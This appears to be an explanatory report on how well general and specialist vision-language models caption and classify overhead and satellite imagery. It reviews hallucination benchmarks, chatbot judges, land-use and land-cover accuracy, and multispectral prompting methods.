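When the prompt warned models that a question might mention things the image does not contain, Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 70.4% to 74.6% and VHM's from 60.6% to 65.7%, according to an automatic judge. Having the model write a one-sentence description before answering was less useful, and on its own it lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate. Using both raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 50.1% to 60.9%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 21.63 percentage points, but it is 10.8 points, or about 22% of the starting rate.

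The models tested on RSHBench, from March 2026, include larger commercial chatbots. For this benchmark, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, took 371 image-question pairs from four existing tests. They had each model write out its reasoning before its answer, and told it to rely only on visible evidence and not to guess. Any unsupported statement in the reasoning or the answer counts as a hallucination, even if the answer is right.

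The table gives the share of outputs with hallucinations, so lower is better here. An output can contain several kinds of error. Three chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max, judged the outputs, and the overall rate is based on their majority vote. The last two columns each show the overall rate according to a single judge.

| Model | Majority vote | Objects | Attributes | Positions | Gemini 3 Pro alone | GPT-5.2 alone |
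|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% | 27% | 11% | 46% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48% | 26% | 29% | 14% | 67% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 33% | 32% | 15% | 45% | 56% |
| GLM-4.6V | 50% | 35% | 21% | 9% | 48% | 53% |
| GeoZero (specialist) | 50% | 33% | 34% | 16% | 64% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52% | 36% | 26% | 12% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 11% | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61% | 44% | 32% | 15% | 57% | 64% |

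About half of the outputs contained something the image did not support, most often a wrong object or attribute. Between 9% and 18% assigned a place or object a role or function that the image cannot establish, an error similar to guessing land use from a roof. Faulty reasoning often accompanied errors about objects and attributes, which is consistent with one misperception leading to another.

LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, did about as well as GPT-4o, but this does not show that the two are equally capable. LLaVA-1.5 may have benefited from writing little, since shorter descriptions contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The judges also disagreed about it more than about any other model.

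RSHallu and RSHBench do not measure how often an ordinary caption is wrong, because both use questions. RSHallu includes trick questions, and many of RSHBench's questions depend on small details. Their error rates also count whole answers, so a long answer with one wrong sentence counts as wrong. Neither benchmark tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Chatbots as judges

Chatbots now do much of this marking because experts are slow and expensive. The chatbot acting as judge usually receives the image, the question, a reference answer and the model's output, and decides whether the output contains a hallucination. But it can misread an overhead image for the same reasons as the model it marks, so its verdicts need checking against human judgments.

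Liu and colleagues made such a check on 100 randomly chosen outputs. GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict as the human annotators on 95, Qwen3-max on 75 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 for GPT-5.2, 0.50 for Qwen3-max and 0.32 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

Agreement between the chatbots would have given a different impression from the human check. Over the full test, Qwen3-max agreed with the majority vote, which includes its own vote, 93% of the time. But judges can make the same mistakes, and two weaker judges can outvote a better one. Based on the human check, GPT-5.2 alone may be a better judge than the panel, though 100 outputs is a small sample.

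The choice of judge changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate of the eight models when its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was the judge, but ranked sixth when GPT-5.2 was. This may reflect a preference for a related model's writing style, or simply Gemini 3 Pro's weaker judgement, which the human check revealed. The choice of judge can also affect whether a remedy appears to work. Liu and colleagues' method of zooming in on the relevant part of the image cut GeoZero's hallucination rate from 50% to 39%, as measured by the judges' majority vote, but the rate barely changed when Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge.

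In RSHallu, the chatbot Qwen-VL-Max judged other models' answers, and its overall rates were close to the experts'. When it reasoned step by step and had the reference answers, the relative difference from the experts' rates averaged 6.4%. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. For VHM's answers about relations between objects, the experts' rate was 80% and Qwen-VL-Max's was 49%. Qwen-VL-Max marked all the answers and the experts only a sample, which may explain part of that gap. Qwen-VL-Max also ranked Qwen2-VL, a model from its own family, first, while the experts ranked it third in a near tie.

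People who caption their own images have no reference answers to give the judge. When Qwen-VL-Max judged without step-by-step reasoning, removing the reference answers raised its average error on image attributes from 19% to 59%, though its overall error hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues trained a small checker to work without reference answers, but it was too lenient. It gave LLaVA-1.5 a hallucination-free rate of 71%, while experts gave it 53%.

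Checks on other kinds of description also give mixed results. *SenseBench* (2026), which tests descriptions of visual quality and distortions in overhead images, reports strong agreement between a chatbot judge and two groups of three annotators. In *RAWDet-7* (2026), which does not use overhead images, a cheap Gemini model's scores for object descriptions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 with human scores. A judge that works well for one kind of caption needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

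### Using captions

The best evidence on ordinary captions of overhead images is a manual check from the early days of these chatbots. Pang and colleagues had Gemini caption 1.4 million overhead images as training data for VHM, then checked 315 of the captions sentence by sentence. Of the 2,002 sentences, 73% were entirely accurate, 10% were entirely inaccurate and 17% were a mixture. Ma and colleagues, who list the collection under an earlier name, report the check in less detail, saying that it found 10.9% of the collection incorrect.

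Errors appeared in 27% of the caption sentences. The captions averaged 6.4 sentences, so if errors occurred independently, only about 13% of captions would have none (0.73 to the power of 6.4). Errors probably cluster in difficult images, so the true share of error-free captions is likely to be higher. Current models may do much better, but even a low error rate per sentence can leave many long captions with a mistake.

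Such captions can still be useful. Pang and colleagues found that models trained on them did better than models trained on shorter captions that were 96.1% accurate. Captions also let a person with thousands of unlabelled images search them for words such as "harbour" or "solar panels", and can help them decide which images to look at first. A person can dismiss a false match in a few seconds by opening the image. Omissions are more serious, because an image whose caption leaves out the harbour will never appear in a search for "harbour". Similarly, a caption that does not mention damage is not evidence that there was none.

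Anything a user wants to quote or count needs checking against the image, especially whether particular objects are present, what their colours and materials are, and what a building is for. Numbers and positions in a caption are no more reliable than the same model's answers to direct questions about them. It helps to ask for short captions of the overall scene and to split longer ones into single claims, as Pang and colleagues did, so that a checker can mark each claim true or false.

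*VRSBench* (2024) is a dataset of overhead images with captions, object descriptions and questions generated by GPT-4V. People spent about 120 seconds checking the text for each image, or 1,004 hours in all. At that pace, one person would need about 33 hours to check 1,000 images, although checking captions alone should be quicker.

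## Labelling land use in high-resolution aerial images

Scene classification means giving a whole image one label from a fixed list, such as "harbour" or "golf course". Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, distinguish it from object detection, which locates individual objects, and from segmentation, which labels every pixel. Test images are usually square tiles cut from aerial or satellite photographs sharp enough to show individual buildings. The PatternNet dataset has 30,400 tiles in 38 classes, AID has 10,000 in 30, and WHU-RS19 has 1,005 in 19. Tiles in the same class can look very different, since a city centre and a suburb may both count as urban, and tiles in different classes can look nearly the same.

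A specialist classifier learns what each label means in a particular dataset from thousands of labelled tiles. A zero-shot chatbot gets only the class names and has to guess how the dataset's creators used them.

### How testers put the question

The tester sends the chatbot an image tile and the full list of classes, and asks which class best describes the image. Software then looks for one of the class names in the reply. In Zhang and Wang's tests the list had 34 classes for PatternNet and 62 for fMoW-WILDS, and neither list included "none of these" or "several of these". The prompt also told the models not to give false information if they were unsure, which is hard to reconcile with requiring them to pick a class. GPT-4V refused to answer only 0.6% of the PatternNet questions and 2.5% of the fMoW ones.

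Later testers have tightened this procedure. Ma and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, had it choose the most likely token at each step, and removed any written reasoning before looking for the label. In *Geo3DVQA*, Tsujimoto, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options because a model may favour an option for its position in the list. Even so, 16.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's short answers and 47.2% of o4-mini's contained no usable choice, mostly because the model repeated the question. A low score can therefore mean that a model misread the image or that it didn't state its answer in the required form.

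### GPT-4V on PatternNet and fMoW

GPT-4V labelled PatternNet fairly well and fMoW very badly.

| Model | Accuracy on PatternNet | Accuracy on fMoW-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| InstructBLIP (FLAN-T5) | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on fMoW, familiar data | – | 0.74 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on fMoW, unfamiliar data | – | 0.49 |

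GPT-4V's lead over LLaVA-v1.5 on fMoW is small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4V's average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.71 on PatternNet and 0.16 on fMoW. Zhang and Wang report 0.19 for fMoW in their summary, but that figure is the accuracy, not the F1. They describe samples of 1,000 and 2,000 images, but their class-by-class results add up to 988 and 2,450. The calculations below use those totals.

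PatternNet's classes are easier to tell apart than fMoW's, partly because Zhang and Wang rearranged them. The framing of the images probably matters too. A PatternNet tile is 256 pixels wide and covers between about 60 and 300 m of ground, so a single pool or tennis court can take up much of the picture, whereas an fMoW label applies to one place in a scene that may contain many others. The table compares GPT-4V's recall on the kinds of place that appear in both tests.

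| Kind of place | Recall on PatternNet | Recall on fMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | 1.00 | 0 |
| Golf course | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Parking | 0.88 | 0 |
| Storage tank | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Solar panels or solar farm | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Runway | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Cemetery or burial site | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Transformer station or substation | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Wastewater or water treatment plant | 0.27 | 0.39 |

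GPT-4V found all 26 swimming pools in PatternNet and none of the 48 in fMoW. It could recognise a pool from above, so the fMoW failures must have another cause, such as pools that are small in the picture or labels that refer to only one of several things in view. The difference between datasets was smaller for golf courses, perhaps because a golf course fills the scene in both.

### Overlapping classes

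Some answers count as wrong only because of how the list of labels is drawn up. Suppose a test has 40 images labelled "airport", 30 labelled "airport terminal" and 30 labelled "airport hangar", and a model answers "airport" every time. It would be marked wrong on 60 images, even though terminals and hangars are parts of airports.

| Class | Images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
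| Airport | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Airport terminal | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airport hangar | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy is 0.40 and the mean F1 is 0.19. If the tester merges the three classes, both scores rise to 1.00, even though the model's answers are the same. The lower scores are relevant to a user who needs to tell terminals from hangars, and the higher ones to a user who wants to find airports.

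On fMoW, GPT-4V identified 21 of the 32 airports but none of the 43 hangars or 39 terminals, some of which it may have labelled as airports. Its precision for airports was only 0.07, which means that it answered "airport" about 300 times. Even if it gave that answer for every hangar and terminal, close to 200 of the images it labelled as airports showed something else.

Qwen-VL-Chat had the same problem more severely, answering "airport" for most of the images. "Airport" comes first alphabetically, so if the prompt listed the classes in that order, the surplus could be due to the model preferring the first option or to software defaulting to it when it failed to read a reply. In either case, merging the airport classes would not make these answers right.

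### Schools, churches and fire stations

On fMoW, GPT-4V tended to label schools, churches, offices and car parks as housing. It identified one of the 70 places of worship and 10 of the 52 schools and other educational institutions. In rural images, it similarly overused "crop field", giving that answer about 260 times although only 56 images had that label. Barns and wind turbines often stand in fields, so some of these answers probably described the surroundings correctly but missed the labelled object.

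GPT-4V also had trouble with housing on PatternNet. It answered "residential" about 120 times and was right 39 times, so about 80 of its roughly 267 errors were wrong "residential" answers. It identified only 2 of the 26 mobile home parks, 10 of the 26 nursing homes and 13 of the 26 coastal mansions. Zhang and Wang list all three among the classes that GPT-4V commonly confused with housing. They also list Christmas tree farms, but in their class-by-class results GPT-4V identified all 26.

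A mobile home park and a mansion are both residential, so these errors are partly due to the list of classes. Counting every missed image in these three classes as correct would raise GPT-4V's accuracy on PatternNet from 0.73 to at most 0.78.

Other land uses are hard to recognise from above. GPT-4V found none of fMoW's 48 fire stations, none of its 32 police stations and one of its 35 hospitals. A police station may look like any medium-sized building beside a car park, and a clearer class name would help little with that. GPT-4V did best on uses with distinctive shapes, with an F1 of 0.78 for stadiums, 0.65 for race tracks and 0.62 for golf courses.

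### How far bad labels excuse the fMoW score

Zhang and Wang attribute the low fMoW score largely to ambiguous labels. Their class-by-class results can be used to set an upper limit on how much the overlapping labels they name could have lowered the score.

| Answers accepted as correct | Extra correct answers, at most | Accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference label | – | 0.19 |
| Also any answer for hangars and terminals | 82 | 0.22 |
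| Also any answer for car parks, schools, places of worship and offices | 207 | 0.31 |

In the last two rows, every answer GPT-4V gave for these six classes counts as correct, including absurd ones. Even then, it would have been wrong on more than two-thirds of the images. A full review of the 62 classes would reveal more overlaps, such as "port" and "shipyard", and raise the limit on its accuracy somewhat. But to match GPT-4V's accuracy on PatternNet, reviewers would have to accept its answers on another 42% of the images.

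Other models have done much better with the same class names. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (Hachnochi, Jaber et al., 2026) reports zero-shot results for CLIP-style models, which compare an image with a short text for each class and choose the closest match. The general-purpose SigLIP2 reached 41.3% on fMoW, and the paper's own specialist model, trained on more than 200 million examples, reached 50.6%. These models are newer than GPT-4V, and the test images may differ. Still, SigLIP2 had no training on fMoW's labels and was right about twice as often as GPT-4V, so the labels cannot be the main reason for GPT-4V's score of 0.19. Matching models also score every class, so they cannot leave out any of the 62 options or give an answer in the wrong form.

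The fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy of 0.74 is a less fair comparison, because the model could learn the habits of fMoW's labellers during training, such as how much of an airport a "terminal" image usually shows. Its accuracy fell to 0.49 on unfamiliar data, which suggests that much of what it had learned did not generalise.

Hachnochi and colleagues object to single-label tests more generally, since one tile may show both an aeroplane and a building. They propose testing models on search instead, where the model ranks all the images for a query such as "car parked on grass" and one image can be a correct result for several queries. A chatbot user can also identify several uses in one image by asking about each separately ("Is there a school in this image?"), although this takes more questions and the accuracy of the answers has to be tested separately.

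### General and specialist models since GPT-4V

"Specialist" here covers two kinds of model. One is a classifier trained on the classes it will label, like the fine-tuned CLIP model. The other is a remote-sensing chatbot trained on many kinds of questions about overhead images, which may be no better prepared for a particular list of classes than a general chatbot.

Ma and colleagues compared general chatbots mainly with remote-sensing chatbots. AID-multi, the last test in the table, uses AID images, but the chatbot must give all the labels that apply.

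| Model | Type | AID | WHU-RS19 | AID-multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | general | 72.8% | 92.4% | 66.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | general | 72.5% | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 68.7% | 90.3% | 41.1% |
| RS-LLaVA | remote sensing | 66.8% | 81.5% | 57.7% |

GPT-4o did best on AID-multi, with 74.7%, but on WHU-RS19 it scored below both general models in the table. Ma and colleagues think WHU-RS19 is the easiest of the tests because it has few classes and very sharp images.

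The general models' lead over GeoChat is small on the two single-label tests and large on AID-multi. GeoChat and RS-LLaVA are older and built on weaker language models, so part of the gap reflects general progress in AI. GeoLLaVA-8K, a remote-sensing model built for very large images, did poorly on most of these datasets. Ma and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to particular forms of instruction during training.

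Some remote-sensing chatbots have much higher published scores. SkySenseGPT's developers reported 92.3% on AID and 97.0% on WHU-RS19, and LHRS-Bot's developers reported 91.3% and 93.2% on the same tests. Ma and colleagues quote these figures but did not rerun either model on these tests, so they have not shown that general chatbots beat the best specialists. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain only part of the gap, since GeoChat, which they did rerun, scored 68.7% on AID against the 72.0% its developers reported.

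Training on the test datasets may explain more. Some remote-sensing chatbots were trained on AID or WHU-RS19, and Ma and colleagues rate the risk of such overlap as medium to high for both. Hachnochi and colleagues note that the training data for RemoteCLIP, a specialist matching model, included images from AID. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of RemoteCLIP scored 91.5% on AID but only 59.3% on PatternNet, where the best general model tested reached 82.8%. Someone who chose a model by its AID score would have picked RemoteCLIP and might have got worse results on other images.

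LHRS-Bench, a test of 690 multiple-choice questions, is less exposed to this problem because its 108 images come directly from Google Earth rather than from public datasets. On its questions about identifying objects or places, GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 77.0%, Qwen3-VL 75.2% and GPT-4o 70.5%. Among the remote-sensing chatbots, Geo-R1 scored 71.9%, ZoomEarth 71.5% and GeoChat 43.4%. Geo-R1 and ZoomEarth are both built on Qwen2.5-VL, a recent general model, so a strong starting model seems to matter more here than specialist training.

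### Fine-tuning on the task itself

Geo3DVQA shows how a general model performs after training on the same kind of question it is tested on. Its aerial images have a ground sample distance of 1 m and come from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Most of its questions concern height and openness, but one group is about the type of land cover and another is about the top land uses. Software generated the reference answers from a map with ten land-cover classes, so even the "land use" questions are closer to what this report calls land cover. Most questions have four options, so the chance level is 25%.

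| Model | Land-cover type | Top land uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| GeoChat | 27.6% | 24.8% |
| TEOChat (remote sensing) | 0.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before fine-tuning | 55.3% | 29.1% |
| Same model, 10,000 training questions | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| Same model, 100,000 training questions | 80.1% | 57.8% |

The small Qwen model matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on land cover before fine-tuning and scored about 25 points higher afterwards. Most of that gain came from the first 10,000 training questions. Training beyond that point improved land-use answers more than land-cover answers, but the model still got 42% of the land-use questions wrong.

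The untrained models' scores need some caution. GPT-4o barely beat guessing on land cover, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did nearly twice as well, and TEOChat's 0.3% is far below what guessing would give. These results suggest that the models had trouble with the question or the answer format as well as with the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost points because some of its replies were unusable. If such replies were as common on the land-cover questions as in the test overall, its accuracy on the questions it did answer would be about 66%, still well below the fine-tuned model's 80%.

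The fine-tuned model also had an advantage it would not have elsewhere, because its test data resembled its training data. Tsujimoto and colleagues kept the training and test areas separate, but both are in the same German state and the questions follow the same templates. The model could therefore learn what local fields and towns look like and which answers fit the templates. A fairer test of its understanding of land cover would use images from another country and differently worded questions.

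None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same on land use in XLRS-Bench, which is a reason not to assume that newer chatbots have solved the problem.

### Class names, definitions and answer formats

A better description of a class should help when a chatbot fails because it doesn't know what the label means, and some failures do seem to have this cause. GPT-4V identified one of the 26 images in PatternNet's "closed road" class, and none of the four open models identified more than three, so the name is probably too vague a description of what the images show. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025), a study of Gemini 2.5, makes the same point about annual and permanent crops, which a model may be unable to tell apart until it has seen examples of each.

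Longer descriptions do not reliably improve accuracy. Baltzi and colleagues tested 17 image-text matching models on 12 datasets, including PatternNet, AID and WHU-RS19. They compared simple phrases, such as "an overhead image of a" followed by the class name, with richer descriptions written by language models. With descriptions by Llama 3.1, the most consistent of these language models, average accuracy rose for nine of the 17 matching models and fell for eight. The researchers suggest the extra text often adds generic or irrelevant details that blur the differences between classes.

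The richer descriptions did better after a small correction. The researchers subtracted the dataset's average from the list of numbers that represents each image, which removes what all the images have in common. For the large version of CLIP, the Llama descriptions then averaged 68.5%, compared with 66.7% for the simple phrases. Chatbot users cannot make this correction because they have no access to those numbers.

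The study does not test chatbots, which can follow instructions that a matching model cannot. A rule such as "choose 'terminal' only if the passenger building fills most of the image" settles a borderline case that a vivid description of an airport would leave unresolved. There is little direct evidence yet that such rules work, so they are worth testing on a small labelled sample.

*GeoVision Labeler* (2025) tested other changes to the prompt in a system where one model describes the image and a second turns the description into a label. When the task was to tell whether an image contained buildings, giving the first model the class names generally improved accuracy. Adding location information from the file name raised it further, from 0.859 to 0.910 when the small model Kosmos-2 wrote the descriptions. The system did worse on UC Merced, another set of aerial tiles, which has 21 classes,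 probably because it confused classes that look alike. The researchers also tried sorting images into broad groups before assigning single classes, which suits users who need only the broad group.

The way a model gives its answer also affects accuracy. *RSJEV* (2026) adapted two small general models to choose a class directly instead of writing out its name. Qwen3.5-0.8B improved from 88.0% to 97.8% on UC Merced, from 91.3% to 96.4% on AID, and from 88.2% to 94.6% on NWPU, which has 45 classes. InternVL3.5-1B gained between 1.4 and 4.0 points. Much of the gap between chatbots and classifiers may therefore come from generating text. A model with under a billion parameters can label these tiles well once it is adapted to the task.

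### Choosing a general or a specialist model

A general chatbot makes most sense when the user has no labelled images or when the list of classes may still change. A planner who decides mid-project to separate warehouses from factories can edit the prompt, while a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. For places with a distinctive shape, in sharp images and with a short list of classes, general models already exceed 90% on WHU-RS19. There is little reason to replace them with a remote-sensing chatbot unless it has done better on images outside its training data.

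A specialist model makes the most sense when the classes are fixed, the images come from one region or sensor, and someone can supply a few thousand labels. Training can then teach the model distinctions that the class names don't convey. In Geo3DVQA, fine-tuning added 25 points on land cover and 29 on land use. By contrast, Llama's richer class descriptions, without the correction, changed average accuracy by less than three points for each model Baltzi and colleagues tested. Geo3DVQA and *RSJEV* both started from small general models, so choosing a specialist often means fine-tuning a general model and keeping much of the general model's existing capabilities.

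A specialist's advantage can shrink quickly outside its training data, as the fall from 0.74 to 0.49 on fMoW shows. A classifier trained on one city's neighbourhoods will probably be less accurate in another country. A specialist may keep part of its advantage if its training data are broad enough. Across Baltzi and colleagues' 12 datasets, the best specialist matching model averaged 71.3% with simple phrases, compared with 68.6% for the best general one.

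The kinds of error matter as much as their number. A chatbot that labels nearly every church and many schools as housing will produce a map with too much housing and almost no churches, and adding more images will not correct this bias. The total area of each land use must then be corrected statistically using a checked sample. For police stations, clinics and places of worship, combining the image with an official register or a street map is likely to help more than switching models, because those sources record what each building is used for.

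## Labelling land cover in coarse satellite images

Most images in the land-use tests were sharp enough to show cars and swimming pools. A single 10 m pixel from Sentinel-2 covers as much ground as 400 pixels at 0.5 m. At that resolution, a detached house is one or two pixels wide, and a narrow road blends into the fields beside it. The image shows only colour, coarse texture such as the patchwork of farmland, and the outlines of large features such as rivers and towns.

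Most tests at this scale use one of two public datasets. BigEarthNet has about 590,000 tiles, each 1.2 km (120 pixels) wide, with labels from the European land-cover map CORINE. Its original 43 classes overlap, so testers usually merge them into 19. EuroSAT has 27,000 tiles, each 640 m (64 pixels) wide and labelled with one of ten classes.

Sentinel-2 records light in 13 bands, but an ordinary colour picture keeps only red, green and blue. Herzog, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *BigEarthNet.txt*, note that visible light may be enough to tell water from forest, but telling mixed forest from coniferous forest takes more bands. Leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light, and the amount varies with the plant. Shortwave infrared responds to moisture. Two forests that are the same green in a photograph can therefore look different in these bands.

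### Scoring several labels per image

A BigEarthNet tile may contain a village, a river and two kinds of forest, so the model has to select every class that applies from 19 options. Testers then calculate precision and recall from its selections.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true labels and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One true label and nothing else | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
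| All 19 options | 0.105 | 1 | 0.19 |

In Zhang and Wang's test of 1,000 tiles, LLaVA-v1.5 came close to listing every option for every question, which would guarantee perfect recall without using the image. Its recall was 0.83, far above GPT-4V's 0.43, but its precision was only 0.27.

LLaVA's F1 was still 0.39, about twice the 0.19 in the example. The tiles had 2.9 labels on average, which raises the score slightly. The main reason is that Zhang and Wang weighted each class by its size, and labels assigned blindly are right more often for common classes. Their class counts imply that a model assigning every label to every tile would also score 0.39.

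### GPT-4V on broad and narrow classes

GPT-4V's weighted F1 was 0.38, so by that measure it did no better than ticking everything. Its pooled F1, which adds up the right and wrong ticks for all classes before computing a single score, was 0.41. Ticking every class in the published results, which list 17 of the 19, would score about 0.29. This suggests that GPT-4V did get some information from the tiles, and the results for single classes show what kind. The last column below gives the F1 for ticking each class on all 1,000 tiles.

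| Class | Tiles with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if always ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land | 408 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Urban fabric | 139 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Inland waters | 125 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Broad-leaved forest | 266 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Mixed forest | 328 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Marine waters | 150 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
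| Pastures | 194 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Coniferous forest | 300 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Natural grassland and sparsely vegetated areas | 17 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Moors, heathland and sclerophyllous vegetation | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

GPT-4V did best on broad classes with plain names, such as arable land, urban fabric and inland waters. It recognised none of the 26 tiles with "moors, heathland and sclerophyllous vegetation" (sclerophyllous shrubs have tough, leathery leaves and are common around the Mediterranean). Zhang and Wang attribute the errors to the low resolution, the missing bands and the fine-grained, technical labels, all of which apply to this class.

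Many of the other errors are confusions between classes of the same broad type of cover. GPT-4V found coniferous forest in about 21 of 300 tiles, but it ticked broad-leaved forest about 520 times, nearly twice as often as the label occurred. It seems to have recognised trees but not their type. It also missed most of the sea and overused "inland waters", perhaps because a 1.2 km-wide tile of open water has no coastline to show that it is sea. It ticked "natural grassland" about 300 times for 17 true cases, and missed over 90% of the pastures. A user who needs only forest, water and grass could merge these classes and avoid many of the errors.

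### Turning extra bands into pictures

A chatbot accepts only ordinary image files, but any spectral band can supply the brightness values of a picture. Two studies from Google used this to give Gemini 2.5 information from outside visible light without retraining it: *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (September 2025) and *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models* (Kim, Mallya and Angelova, April 2026). Both use the same basic procedure.

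1. Make the ordinary colour picture from the red, green and blue bands, rescaling each band to run from 0 to 255.
2. Make a false-colour picture by showing near-infrared as red, red as green, and green as blue. Healthy vegetation then appears bright red.
3. Compute an index for each pixel from pairs of bands. The vegetation index is (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red). The water index is (green − near-infrared) ÷ (green + near-infrared). The moisture index compares near-infrared with shortwave infrared in the same way, once for each of two shortwave bands.
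4. Turn each index into a picture with a colour scale, such as red through yellow to green for vegetation, or white to blue for water.
5. Write a prompt that lists the satellite's bands, explains which of them went into each picture, and adds that the moisture pictures help to identify wet and dry areas.
6. Send all six pictures with the prompt and a numbered list of classes, and ask for the numbers of all classes that apply. For EuroSAT, ask for one.

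An index can help distinguish surfaces that look much alike in a photograph. Suppose a dark forest and a lake both reflect 3% of red light and 5% of green light, but the forest reflects 35% of near-infrared light and the lake 1%. The water index is then −0.75 for the forest and 0.67 for the lake, so the two get very different colours in the index picture. Both studies show a EuroSAT forest that Gemini mistook for a sea or lake when given only the ordinary picture but labelled correctly when given all six pictures.

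Kim and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. One was a short definition of each class, such as "Trees mixed with crops/pasture" for agro-forestry. The other was an instruction for Gemini to propose two or three classes, look for evidence for each and name the pictures that contained it, and only then answer.

### How much the bands contribute

On BigEarthNet with 19 classes, each version of the prompt did better than the one before it.

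| What Gemini 2.5 received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 0.542 | 0.335 | 0.414 |
| Six pictures with explanations | 0.566 | 0.377 | 0.453 |
| The same, with class definitions | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.507 |
| The same six pictures, with step-by-step checking | 0.552 | 0.502 | 0.523 |

The rise from 0.453 to 0.523 required no new image data, since all three multispectral versions used the same six pictures. Almost all of it came from higher recall. The precision and recall figures imply that Gemini first gave about two-thirds as many labels as the reference and, with step-by-step checking, about nine-tenths as many. Asking for two or three candidates may simply have kept Gemini from giving too few labels.

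A smaller test on 1,000 tiles separates the effect of the bands from that of the prompt.

| Prompt | F1, ordinary picture only | F1, all six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.410 | 0.479 |
| With class definitions | – | 0.526 |
| With step-by-step checking | 0.529 | 0.534 |

The extra pictures added 0.069 to the overall score with the simple prompt but only 0.005 with step-by-step checking, too little to distinguish from chance on a sample of this size. The ordinary colour picture with the step-by-step prompt also scored higher than all six pictures with the simple prompt. On this evidence, most of the improvement is available with only a colour picture, although Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to make multispectral data usable. The extra pictures could still help with particular classes, such as types of forest, without much effect on the overall score.

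Explaining how each picture was made seems to matter slightly more than including the extra bands. Without the explanations, F1 fell from 0.534 to 0.518, below the score for the ordinary picture alone. Chatbots probably can't be relied on to interpret a false-colour image without an explanation. Ma and colleagues asked leading models to tell true-colour, false-colour and radar images apart and found the answers generally unsatisfactory.

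Scores from the two tables are not directly comparable. With the same six pictures and simple prompt, the same model scored 0.453 in the main test and 0.479 on the 1,000 tiles, so the choice of tiles alone moved the result by 0.026. Both Gemini studies also compare their scores with GPT-4V's 0.38, which is an average weighted by class size, but Gemini's score with the ordinary picture may be pooled, because it exactly matches the F1 calculated from its overall precision and recall. If it is, the equivalent GPT-4V score is 0.41, which means Gemini 2.5 did no better than GPT-4V from an ordinary picture and its clear lead begins with the better prompts.

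### EuroSAT and models trained on satellite bands

On EuroSAT, Gemini's accuracy rose from 66.3% with visible light alone to 69.1% with the six pictures, 70.7% with class definitions and 72.7% with step-by-step checking. Kim and colleagues did not report a EuroSAT result for step-by-step checking with visible light alone, so it is unclear how much of the 6.4-point gain depended on the extra bands.

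The general chatbots that Ma and colleagues tested did worse. GPT-4o scored highest among them, at 56.8%. InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 53.2% and 28.5%, although they were practically tied on the sharp aerial tiles of AID and WHU-RS19, so success on sharp images is a poor guide to success on coarse ones. The remote-sensing chatbots RS-LLaVA and GeoChat had no advantage, scoring 50.4% and 35.4%. Ma and colleagues point out that such models are mostly trained on very sharp images.

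A worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.7% to 72.4%, a larger gain than Gemini got from all the changes together, although the result is no longer zero-shot. An example can show what a class looks like in this dataset, which neither a class name nor an extra band conveys. If even a few labelled tiles are available, this is worth trying before preparing index pictures.

Specialist models can make better use of the bands beyond visible light, but only after suitable training. In *Towards True Multispectral Vision-Language Models for Earth Observation*, Wolf, Rolih and Čehovin Zajc (2026) tested image-text matching models with and without these bands. None of the models had been trained on EuroSAT's labels.

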